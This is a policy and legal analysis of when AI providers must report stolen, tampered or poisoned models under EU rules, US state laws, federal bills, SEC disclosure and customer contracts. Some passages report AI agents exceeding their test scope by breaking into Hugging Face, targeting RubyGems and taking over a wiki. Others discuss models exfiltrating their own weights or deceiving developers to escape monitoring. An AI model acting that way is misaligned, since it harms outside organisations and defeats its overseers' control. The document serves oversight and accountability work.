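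A provider could try to fit a theft into one of the four harms. The weights may be its most valuable property, but it still has them after the thief copies them, and the AI Office seems unlikely to need an urgent report of a company's own commercial loss. The fundamental rights ground is a better fit if the intruder also took personal data, as often happens. But a data theft doesn't necessarily mean that the company broke data protection law, so to report on this ground it might have to say that its own security fell short. The word "indirectly" makes a theft easier to report once somebody has used the stolen model to hurt people, but by then a report is much less useful.

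The rest of the Act also provides little basis for requiring a report of model theft. Its preamble calls for a report when the development or use of a model "causes a serious incident", and theft is neither development nor use. The same passage mentions model theft only as something providers should protect against. The Act also refers to an incident of an "AI system", and a file of weights on a storage server is hardly a working system.

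The five-day deadline in the European Commission's Code probably covers the theft of a model, but the wording leaves room for argument. The Code's deadlines apply when the model's "involvement" led to the breach, and a thief can use a stolen password to take a model that played no part in the theft. Read narrowly, the five-day deadline would cover a model that hacks someone else or copies itself, but not one that a person steals. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Code's definition of exfiltration, which expressly includes unauthorised actors. The Code also defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term covers, so exfiltration always counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the text in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

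A theft with no known harm is probably a serious incident under the Code, but not under the Act alone. Latham & Watkins listed the criteria for reporting among the questions the Code leaves unanswered, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Some provider will probably have to decide whether to report such a theft before a court settles the matter.

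Signatories have good reasons to report within five days anyway. They recognise in the Code that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and Article 55 requires the authorities to keep the information they receive, including trade secrets, confidential. If a provider wrongly decides not to report, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

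Reporting also carries a risk for the provider. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity as well as reporting, so a report of stolen weights may lead the AI Office to ask whether the provider had it. The law firm act legal says in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it remains to be seen whether the principle of no admission will hold in practice. But the AI Office will ask the same question if it learns of the theft from a newspaper, and the provider will then also have to explain why it did not report it.

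A provider that hasn't signed the Code has the same duty under Article 55 but no fixed deadlines. It must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". Latham & Watkins expect that the AI Office may look for standards comparable to the Code's, although holding a non-signatory to every detail would undermine the idea that signing is voluntary. A non-signatory such as Meta would be sensible to set its own deadlines in writing before an incident. If it allows itself more than five days to report stolen weights, it should be ready to explain why.

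### What the report must contain

The Code lists nine items of information, and the first seven belong in the first report. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to a stolen or altered model.

| Item | In the first report? | What the provider might write |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, or best estimates | Yes | When the intruder got in and lost access; when the altered version went live and came down |
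| 2. Harm and victims | Yes | "None known" for many thefts; the customers who relied on altered answers |
| 3. Chain of events | Yes | The route from a stolen login to a copied file or an edited prompt |
| 4. Model involved | Yes | The exact version |
| 5. Available material on the model's involvement | Yes | A description of the logs, file hashes and transcripts it holds |
| 6. Response so far and planned | Yes | Access closed, keys replaced, earlier version restored |
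| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Yes | Warn other providers about the same intruder |
| 8. Root cause, with relevant inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | Not required | How the attack worked and why nothing stopped it |
| 9. Connected patterns from monitoring | Not required | Earlier attempts that failed |

A provider needs forensic evidence to report the chain of events, the available material, the root cause and the connected patterns. It usually needs such evidence for the dates too, because it has to reconstruct them from logs. The provider can still complete the first report in five days, because the Code requires only a description of the available material. It can list its logs without having analysed or handed over all of them.

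The list is better suited to reporting harm a model has caused than to reporting its theft. The root-cause item covers the outputs that led to the incident, but in a theft there may be none. No item covers how much of the weights the thief took, whether the files were encrypted, or whether the copy would run. An authority would most want these facts after a theft, so the provider should volunteer them under the chain-of-events item.

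The Code requires providers to report "to the best of their knowledge" and to record in the report any information they don't yet have. It helps to say whether missing information is still being gathered or doesn't exist. The AI Office can expect an answer in the next update if a provider writes "We are still examining the traffic logs for 3 to 9 May", but will know the gap is permanent if the provider writes "We kept no traffic logs for 3 to 9 May". A blank field could mean either. Providers may redact only what other EU law requires them to. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident.

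Good record-keeping has to begin before an incident. The Code warns that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider notices a problem. Signatories agree to monitor outside sources, such as media reports and research papers, and to tell users and downstream firms how to report incidents to them. A customer may well be the first to notice that a model's answers have changed.

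The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the template's fields follow Commitment 9, and a provider can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. act legal noted that the template has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. A provider should add this at the top, with the date and time up to which the facts are correct. Otherwise, a reader with three versions may not know which to trust.

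### Changed prompts and poisoned models

An altered model fits the Act's definition better than a stolen one, because a model that gives wrong answers after tampering is plainly malfunctioning. It fits the Code's list of events less well. The Code defines a system prompt but sets no deadline for reporting an unauthorised change to one, or for reporting poisoned training data, so the provider has to look at what the change led to.

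Suppose someone edits the system prompt of a pharmacy's chatbot so that it recommends double doses. The provider has 15 days to report the incident if a customer is hospitalised, and 10 days if a customer dies. If an altered model permanently shuts down part of a power grid, the deadline is two days. When an incident fits several categories, the provider should meet the shortest deadline.

If nobody has come to harm, the only remaining heading is a serious cybersecurity breach. An outsider who breaks in and rewrites the prompt has carried out a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, so the provider should assume that it has five days to report. The same edit by an employee is harder to classify. The change that made Grok talk about "white genocide" in May 2025 looks like an insider's work, and it's doubtful that it would have qualified as a serious cybersecurity breach. The provider would then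 have to ask whether the answers infringed laws against discrimination and, if they did, report within 15 days. A provider that doesn't yet know whether an insider or an outsider made the edit should work to the five-day deadline.

Poisoning raises the same problem. An attacker who breaks into the training system has breached the provider's security, but the Code doesn't say whether it is a cyberattack to edit public web pages that the provider later collects, without ever entering its systems. I would treat a poisoned model that customers already have as reportable if the planted behaviour is dangerous, but the text doesn't settle this.

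A backdoor that the provider finds before anyone has triggered it is probably a near miss, which the European Commission's Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. But as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, they can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report, the risk assessment it gives to the AI Office. The AI Office may therefore still learn about the backdoor later.

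### Other EU duties

The same event can trigger several other notices, some of them due well before the report to the AI Office.

| Law | When it applies | First notice due |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The incident also exposed personal data, such as stored conversations | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| NIS2, the directive on network security | A covered company, such as a cloud or data-centre firm, has a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
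| Cyber Resilience Act | A digital product sold in the EU has a severe security incident, or attackers are exploiting a flaw in it | 24 hours, then 72 hours; in force since 11 September 2026 |
| Article 73 of the AI Act | A high-risk AI system causes a serious incident | 15 days, or sooner for deaths and critical infrastructure |

Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* describes AI Act reporting as parallel to the GDPR notice, not a substitute for it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches, so a provider should check which version is in force. The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to cover an app or a downloadable model than a service that customers reach only online.

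Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to national market surveillance authorities. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In practice, the Article 73 duty won't apply until those dates. The postponement doesn't affect Article 55. The European Commission (2025) excluded Article 55 reports from its draft guidance on Article 73, so providers can't rely on that guidance when reporting stolen weights.

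Customers may also have to file reports. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that banks and other financial firms must report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A bank that used an altered model to assess loans would need the provider to supply dates and affected versions quickly.

A provider could therefore have to send a warning to one authority on the first day, a notice to another on the third, and a report to the AI Office on the fifth. It should write all three from a single dated list of facts. Otherwise, the authorities may compare the documents and find three different start dates for the same incident.

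### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, ask for access to a model, require safety measures, impose fines, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that technical discussions with providers remain its first choice. Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team.

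The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said publicly that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this. The requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. The requests may be the same ones that Mätzler dates to August.

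Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a May 2026 incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers made the incident public in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be reading the reporting duty narrowly and reporting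 only its most serious known case.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a forum. Hennis wrote on 8 September that the Commission had confirmed a serious incident report about it, and took this as a sign that providers will report events below the legal threshold. Ten days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Euractiv is more likely to be right, partly because it had its own contact with the Commission. Also, the phrase Hennis quotes from the spokesperson, "not just a tick-box", appears in the title of an earlier Euractiv story, which the later one cites for the lack of a report. If Euractiv is right, the incident is not evidence that companies report more than the law requires.

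In all of these cases, a model attacked or misused somebody else's systems. No published case involves stolen weights, a poisoned model or a tampered prompt, so there is no public example yet of the five-day deadline for exfiltration being applied.

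## Reports due in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Under all three laws, stolen or altered weights count as such an incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. A provider that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt may therefore have to report it to the European Union within five days, but not to any American state. Congress has not passed an AI reporting law, though members introduced three bills in the summer of 2026. A company with listed shares may also have to tell its investors about a theft or alteration.

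### The three state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template, and much of their wording is the same. The details below come from the reporting section of California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

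| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
| When stolen or altered weights count | If death or bodily injury results | The same | The same |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | The same |
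| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
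| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

As of December 2026, only California's duty applies. From January, a developer that has to report in all three states should work to the 72-hour deadline and send the same facts to each. New York's wording gives two starting points for the clock, and a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred will usually come before a formal determination that it has. A developer therefore shouldn't expect to gain time by delaying the determination.

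In Illinois, the duty to report incidents starts on 1 January 2027, as do registration with the state, transparency reports on new models and protection for whistleblowers. Only the Act's requirements for a published safety framework and an annual independent audit start later, on 1 January 2028. Summaries of the law can mislead on these dates. The comparison table in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 2027 for "disclosure" and 2028 for "framework/audit", but no date for incident reports. The Illinois agency must set up a channel for incident reports, but the Act doesn't set a date for this. A developer that needs to report before the channel exists should write directly to the agency and the Attorney General.

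The computing threshold in these states' laws is ten times the EU's, so some models are subject to reporting duties in Europe but not in these states. The laws apply only to whoever trains the model, so a hosting company such as Fireworks has no duty under them to report a break-in.

Developers above the threshold must report incidents whatever their revenue. In Illinois, however, the penalties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller developer that doesn't report an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under it. Latham & Watkins list maximum penalties of $1 million in California, and of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. The EU's maximum is far higher.

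### Thefts that injure nobody

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means that the model materially contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways
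- loss of control of the model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The theft of a complete set of weights is in the first group, and is reportable only once somebody is hurt. This holds even if the thief sells the weights to a foreign government or publishes them on the open internet. The "bodily injury" needn't be serious, but it must be physical. If criminals used a stolen model to cause $900 million in damage and injured nobody, the developer would owe no report under the first heading, and the damage would be too small for the second.

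The threshold also changes what the developer has to discover before it must report. Suppose it learns on 1 March 2027 that someone has copied its weights. On 10 September the police tell it that a criminal used the copy to attack a hospital's computers and that a patient was injured. The New York and Illinois reports are due by 13 September and the California report by 25 September. A signatory of the EU's Code would have had to report by 6 March, six months before the attack. The American deadlines start only when the developer hears about the injury, which it may never do, because a hospital under attack is unlikely to know which model wrote the malicious software.

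The 24-hour rule probably doesn't fill this gap. It applies when a developer finds that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On a literal reading, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it has already injured someone, so the rule doesn't cover a theft that is about to cause its first injury. When lives are at risk, a sensible developer would call the police or the FBI anyway and let its lawyers work out whether the law required a report.

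The laws also leave it unclear whether some alterations must be reported. They define a model weight as a numerical parameter, so changing a system prompt or a filter doesn't modify the weights. If a pharmacy chatbot with an altered prompt put a customer in hospital, the developer would have to decide whether it had lost "control" of the model, a term that the New York and Illinois laws don't define. Lawyers could argue either way about whether data poisoning is an unauthorised modification, because the attacker changes the weights only indirectly, through training that the developer itself carried out and authorised.

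The laws may apply more easily when a model copies its own weights to an outside server than when a person steals them. If the model deceived its developer to do so, the fourth heading could apply even without any injury, provided that the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

States may still learn of a theft indirectly. New York and Illinois forbid frontier developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer whose weights have been stolen therefore risks breaking the law if it keeps telling the public that they are secure. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will also have access to everything they reasonably need, and developers must publish a redacted copy of the auditors' report. But audits are annual, so a thief could have been running the model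 for many months before the next one.

### How New York narrowed its law

New York's legislature first tied reporting to risk. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, required companies to report any "safety incident". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists theft, unauthorised access and escape of the weights among the events that qualified, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An event could qualify even if it caused no critical harm, which meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, used the theft of a dangerous model as its example of what companies would have to disclose.

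The 2025 text also covered unauthorised use of a model and the critical failure of controls, including those that limit who can modify it. That text would have required Anthropic to decide whether outsiders' use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed an increased risk of critical harm. A large distillation campaign through fraudulent accounts would have raised the same question. The current law covers either event only if it fits one of the four narrower headings.

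Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported in December that lawmakers had amended the Act at the last minute to bring it closer to California's law, but still listed the definition of harm and the speed of reporting as differences. On 8 January 2026 Senator Gounardes introduced the bill that replaced the 2025 text with a new article. The new article uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the requirement of death or bodily injury, but keeps New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

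Other parts of the law became milder too. An early print of the 2025 bill, published by the New York State Senate, allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the current maximums. It would also have sent reports to the state's homeland security division, which deals with security threats, but they will now go to an office within the financial regulator.

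The findings at the start of the 2026 bill don't explain why New York dropped the risk trigger. They describe the purpose of incident reports as keeping authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", which suits the old trigger better than the new one. The most likely reason is that the state wanted its law to match California's while politicians in Washington were debating whether to override state AI laws. States with identical definitions can answer the complaint that companies face a patchwork of rules. If so, New York may have adopted the threshold along with the rest of California's template, without separately deciding that thefts without victims should go unreported.

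Illinois legislators then modelled SB 315 on the California and New York laws, hoping to further a national standard, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, and the state's House passed it unanimously. Three states have the same definition, but two of them borrowed it, so their agreement is weaker evidence of its merits than it might seem.

### What a state report contains

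A report to any of the three states can be very short. The forms that the agencies must provide have four items:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short and plain statement describing it
4. whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

One sentence could satisfy the third item: "An intruder copied the weights of our model on 1 March, and police have linked the copy to an attack in which a hospital patient was injured." The developer doesn't have to say how much of the weights the thief took, how the thief got in, whether the thief still has access, what logs survive or which customers might be affected. It makes sense to give the dates of both the theft and the injury, since together they make up the incident.

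The three laws allow a developer to amend its first report if it learns more but, unlike the EU's Code, don't require it to. State officials who want more than four items will have to ask, and a developer will probably save time by volunteering the facts it has already compiled for the EU.

All three states exempt these reports from public-records requests. Officials can pass them to other parts of government, but in California and Illinois they must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, security or public safety. The public will see only anonymised, aggregated figures, which California must publish annually from 1 January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. The reporting rules don't require a developer to notify its customers, and customers can't expect to learn about a theft from the state.

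A developer can report a theft that has hurt nobody, but it should ask about confidentiality first. The exemptions from disclosure cover reports of a "critical safety incident", and such a theft isn't one. A journalist might therefore obtain a voluntary report that the law would have protected if it were compulsory. Before sending a document, the developer could telephone the agency to ask which exemption would apply, and label any trade secrets.

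### Should the law wait for a victim?

Arnold and Llerena wrote their article after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report even this incident. Nobody was injured, so three of the four categories of reportable incident didn't apply, leaving only the one on deception. The models had bypassed restrictions, but public accounts didn't show whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, so an attack on a real company was probably outside its scope. Arnold and Llerena thought an increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to show, since the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

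Their objection to the laws goes beyond this case. Governments require incident reports because companies know far more about the technology than officials do. If a law requires a report only after serious harm, the reports will mostly cover what officials already know. The fourth heading has a different fault. A developer often can't tell whether an event involved deception or greater risk until someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable "even in the absence of harm", but would keep narrow triggers for disclosures that cost a company more to prepare.

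For stolen weights, a report made after an injury could tell officials something new, because they may know that a hospital was attacked without knowing that a stolen model was involved. But such a report comes too late to be of much use. In the first days after a theft, investigators can still trace the servers that received the files, and cloud companies can watch for someone trying to run a very large model under a new account. Six months later, the thief may have made a dozen copies.

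There is still a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold. "Unauthorised access" to weights is a broad phrase. In a company with thousands of staff, it would cover an engineer who opened a folder that her permissions should have blocked. If every such event produced a report, a small state office could miss the important one. Every report of a real theft also describes a weakness in the defences of a company that spies want to get into, so three state agencies holding such reports would become targets themselves. State emergency agencies, unlike the FBI, have little power to pursue a foreign intelligence service. Arnold and Llerena themselves accept that states often lack the resources and expertise for national security matters, and that the federal government will often play the central role.

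People can also check whether a death or injury has occurred. New York's earlier test of "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" would have left a company's security team debating probabilities under a 72-hour deadline. Arnold and Llerena's own proposal is even vaguer in places. They suggest that reporting should depend on which information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk, and rely on regulators to turn this into usable rules.

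A broad duty to report might discourage companies from looking for break-ins, because a company that finds nothing has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in risk assessments and propose a minimum that every company must carry out. A legal requirement for developers to keep access logs for their weights could work in the same way.

These points are much stronger objections to a duty to report every instance of unauthorised access than to a duty to report the likely theft of a usable copy. Very few companies train models this large, and such thefts ought to be rare, so reports wouldn't overwhelm the agencies. The test is also reasonably clear. The report could be three lines long, and where a fuller report would interfere with containment, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a bare notice first and the details later. If state offices are the wrong place for such secrets,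 lawmakers can choose a better recipient instead of dropping the duty. Arnold and Llerena have the better argument on the theft of weights.

### Bills in Congress

Three federal bills from the summer of 2026 deal with incidents of this kind. They differ considerably in how they treat model weights, so the texts are worth reading as well as the press releases.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce. They would have seven days from when they knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had occurred. Reportable events include unauthorised access to weights, theft, and evidence that someone has exfiltrated or "materially compromised" the weights. Attempted theft also counts if the developer judges that it had a credible prospect of success.

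The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, starts with the same four categories as the state laws, but omits their reference to death and bodily injury in the category covering model weights. Any unauthorised access to weights, or their unauthorised modification or exfiltration, would have to be reported to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that it had occurred. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

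The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, with Moran as co-sponsor, is mainly about shutting models down. It would also require a report to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of a "covered incident", which includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights but not a person stealing them.

The table applies the state laws and the bills to events in which nobody has been hurt.

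| Event | State laws | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies the weights | No report | Report | Report | No report |
| A thief comes close but never reaches the weights | No report | Report, if the attempt had a credible prospect | No report | No report |
| Someone changes the weights without permission | No report | Probably a report | Report | No report, unless the model did it |
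| An employee rewrites the system prompt | No report | Probably no report | No report | No report |
| A model gets hold of its own weights | Report only if it used deception and showed greater catastrophic risk | Report, outside a testing environment | Report | Report, outside structured testing |

None of the bills clearly covers an employee rewriting a system prompt, as seems to have happened to Grok in May 2025. They were evidently written to address theft and models that escape human control.

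The AI Incident Reporting Act has the most carefully drafted provisions on theft. It defines weights as material sufficient to reproduce a model, substantially reproduce it or use it, so stealing a useless fragment might not require a report of theft, though the attempt might have to be reported. It requires more information than the states do, including the suspected attacker, the route in and the safeguard that failed, as well as further reports as facts emerge. To address the fear of lawsuits, it would prevent anyone from using the report as evidence against the developer in court, and governments from using it to bring an enforcement action, except over the reporting duty itself. Plaintiffs could still sue using evidence they obtained independently.

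The FRONTIER Act is simpler, and its coverage of incidents involving weights is the broadest. Read literally, it would require a federal report within three days even if an engineer had only opened the wrong folder. The Under Secretary who would receive the reports could add items to the form, but the bill itself defines what counts as an incident, so Congress should add a materiality test before passing it.

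The Kill Switch Act may not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, although Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presented it as a response to that incident. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI was running a test when its models got out, though arguably the test was no longer structured by the time they reached another company's servers. The printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which may explain the mismatch. Unlike the other bills, this one sets duties for a company that the government orders to restrict or shut down a model. The company would have to preserve the weights and usage records and, as far as practicable, notify every operator and user that the order might affect.

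None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December. Moran introduced his reporting bill in late June and the Kill Switch Act followed on 23 July, while the text of the FRONTIER Act dates from 22 July. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported at the time that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework. On 6 August Lieu was still pressing for his bill to pass within the year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

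A federal law could also change developers' duties to the states. All three state laws let a developer comply by following a federal reporting standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Illinois also requires the federal law to mandate independent audits. The FRONTIER Act requires audits and has a 72-hour deadline, so it could plausibly qualify in all three states.

### When a listed company must tell investors

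Companies with shares listed in the United States have a separate duty that is not specific to AI. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a company that suffers a material cybersecurity incident must disclose it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the public form for important news between regular reports. The company must decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it, and must file within four business days of deciding that it is. A company that discovers a theft on Monday 1 March 2027 and judges it material on Thursday 4 March has until Wednesday 10 March to file.

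The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely effect on the company. It doesn't have to include technical details that would hamper the response. If the company doesn't yet know something the form asks for, it says so and files an amendment later. Foreign companies listed in the United States mostly file Form 6-K instead, under looser rules. Banking associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05, so a company should check the current text before relying on these deadlines.

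Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US Supreme Court set that test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). For events whose consequences are still uncertain, it held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that a company should weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude. A theft can therefore be material even if it has caused no injury and there is no proof that a competitor is already using what was stolen.

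The same theft of model weights can be material to one company but not to another. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the stolen copy will reach competitors and that this would cost the owner $10 billion in lost business, for an expected loss of $3 billion. For a company worth $40 billion that sells little besides this model, that is 7.5% of its value, and investors would want to know. For a conglomerate worth $2 trillion, it is 0.15%. Courts don't apply a fixed percentage, though, and the SEC expects companies to also consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitive position. A conglomerate that has told investors its future depends on AI would find it hard to argue that the theft of its best model doesn't matter to them.

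Whether a theft is material also depends on the age of the model. Weights lose commercial value quickly, because a better model usually comes out within months. A Form 8-K protects only investors, and the theft of a model that the company is about to withdraw may be immaterial to them but still dangerous to the public if the model can help someone build a weapon.

The SEC rule covers more cases of altered models than the state laws do. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's information systems or the information in them. An employee's secret edit to a system prompt affects integrity, so a listed company would have to disclose it if the consequences were material, for instance if large customers cancelled their contracts. The definition also covers systems that the company uses but doesn't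 own, so a listed developer would also have to disclose a material theft that took place on a cloud company's servers.

The closest precedent is the theft of source code from F5, which makes software and equipment for managing network traffic. F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers working for a foreign government had got into its systems. In its Form 8-K of 15 October, it disclosed that they had taken some of the source code for its main product, along with information about flaws it hadn't yet fixed. The company said the theft had not had a material impact on its operations, but its shares fell by about 10% the day after the filing.

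F5 could wait more than two months because the Department of Justice had decided in September that a delay was justified. The SEC rule allows this if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it. The theft of a frontier model is an obvious candidate for such a delay, but the company must obtain it within four business days of deciding that the theft is material. It therefore needs to call the FBI, which handles these requests, while it is still working out whether the theft is material.

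A privately held developer generally has no duty to file a Form 8-K, but its investors may have a contractual right to be told about a theft. If a listed cloud company stored the weights, it would have to consider whether the break-in was material to its shareholders. If it was, the cloud company might give the first public notice of the theft.

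## Telling customers and others who run the model

Under EU and US state-level rules, model incidents are reported to governments, so a customer mostly depends on its contract to learn that a model was stolen or altered. In their standard contracts, the largest cloud companies promise to notify a customer when someone accesses its data without authorisation, but they don't clearly promise this when someone steals the model or changes its behaviour. A customer that wants notice of those events should negotiate for it.

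### What providers promise in their contracts

The promise is usually in a data processing addendum, an attachment to the main contract that covers how the provider handles the customer's data. The table gives the terms of three large providers as of 2025. Companies often revise these documents, so a customer should check the copy it signed.

| Provider | Name for the event | Data covered | How soon the customer hears |
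|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | "Data Incident" | Data that the customer or its users put into the service | "promptly and without undue delay" |
| Amazon Web Services | "Security Incident" | Personal data uploaded under the customer's accounts | "without undue delay" |
| Microsoft | "Security Incident" | All data the customer provides, including software, plus personal data | "promptly and without undue delay" |

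None of the three gives a deadline in hours. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar addenda, which require notice when a breach affects the customer's personal data.

All three companies define "security incident" with a formula from the GDPR, under which the breach must lead to the loss, alteration, disclosure or similar misuse of the customer's data. The provider's own weights aren't the customer's data, so a thief could copy the whole model without triggering the clause. It is less clear whether the clause covers a customer's modified version of the model. The provider's machines produced those weights, but from the customer's examples, and a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. The customer would have a good argument that it should be notified, but a contract that mentioned modified models would protect it better.

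An altered model is even harder to fit under these definitions. They include "alteration", and OpenAI and Anthropic count outputs as customer content, so a customer could argue that someone who tampered with the model altered the customer's content. But nobody changed an existing record, because the model produced a bad answer in the first place. Both companies also leave customers to judge whether outputs suit their purposes.

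An intruder who can change a model can often read customers' requests too, so customers may get a notice that covers only the data. On 9 November 2026 the hosting company NEAR AI published a prompt and fairly detailed notice, *Security Incident Report* (2026). An intruder had exploited a flaw in its serving software and could run code on one inference server, a machine that runs models for customers. The section "What was affected" listed the account details of about 100 users, 18 agents, two customers' keys, and requests that the intruder could have observed on 8 November. It didn't say whether the intruder could have changed the answers that customers received that day. Someone who can run code on an inference server may well be able to change the answers it sends, and a customer that had used them would want to know if NEAR AI had ruled this out.

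A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for a clause like this:

> The provider will notify the customer within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect an unauthorised change to the weights, system prompt, filters or serving software of any version the customer has used. The notice will identify the version and give the best available estimate of when the change began and ended. The provider will also notify the customer if someone has probably stolen the weights of a version the customer still uses.

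A small firm buying access by credit card won't get this clause, but an intermediary might get it for thousands of small firms. OpenRouter, for example, said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it would require assurances and validation before restoring the "zero data retention" privacy label to hosts that had lost it. It could ask for notice of altered models in the same way.

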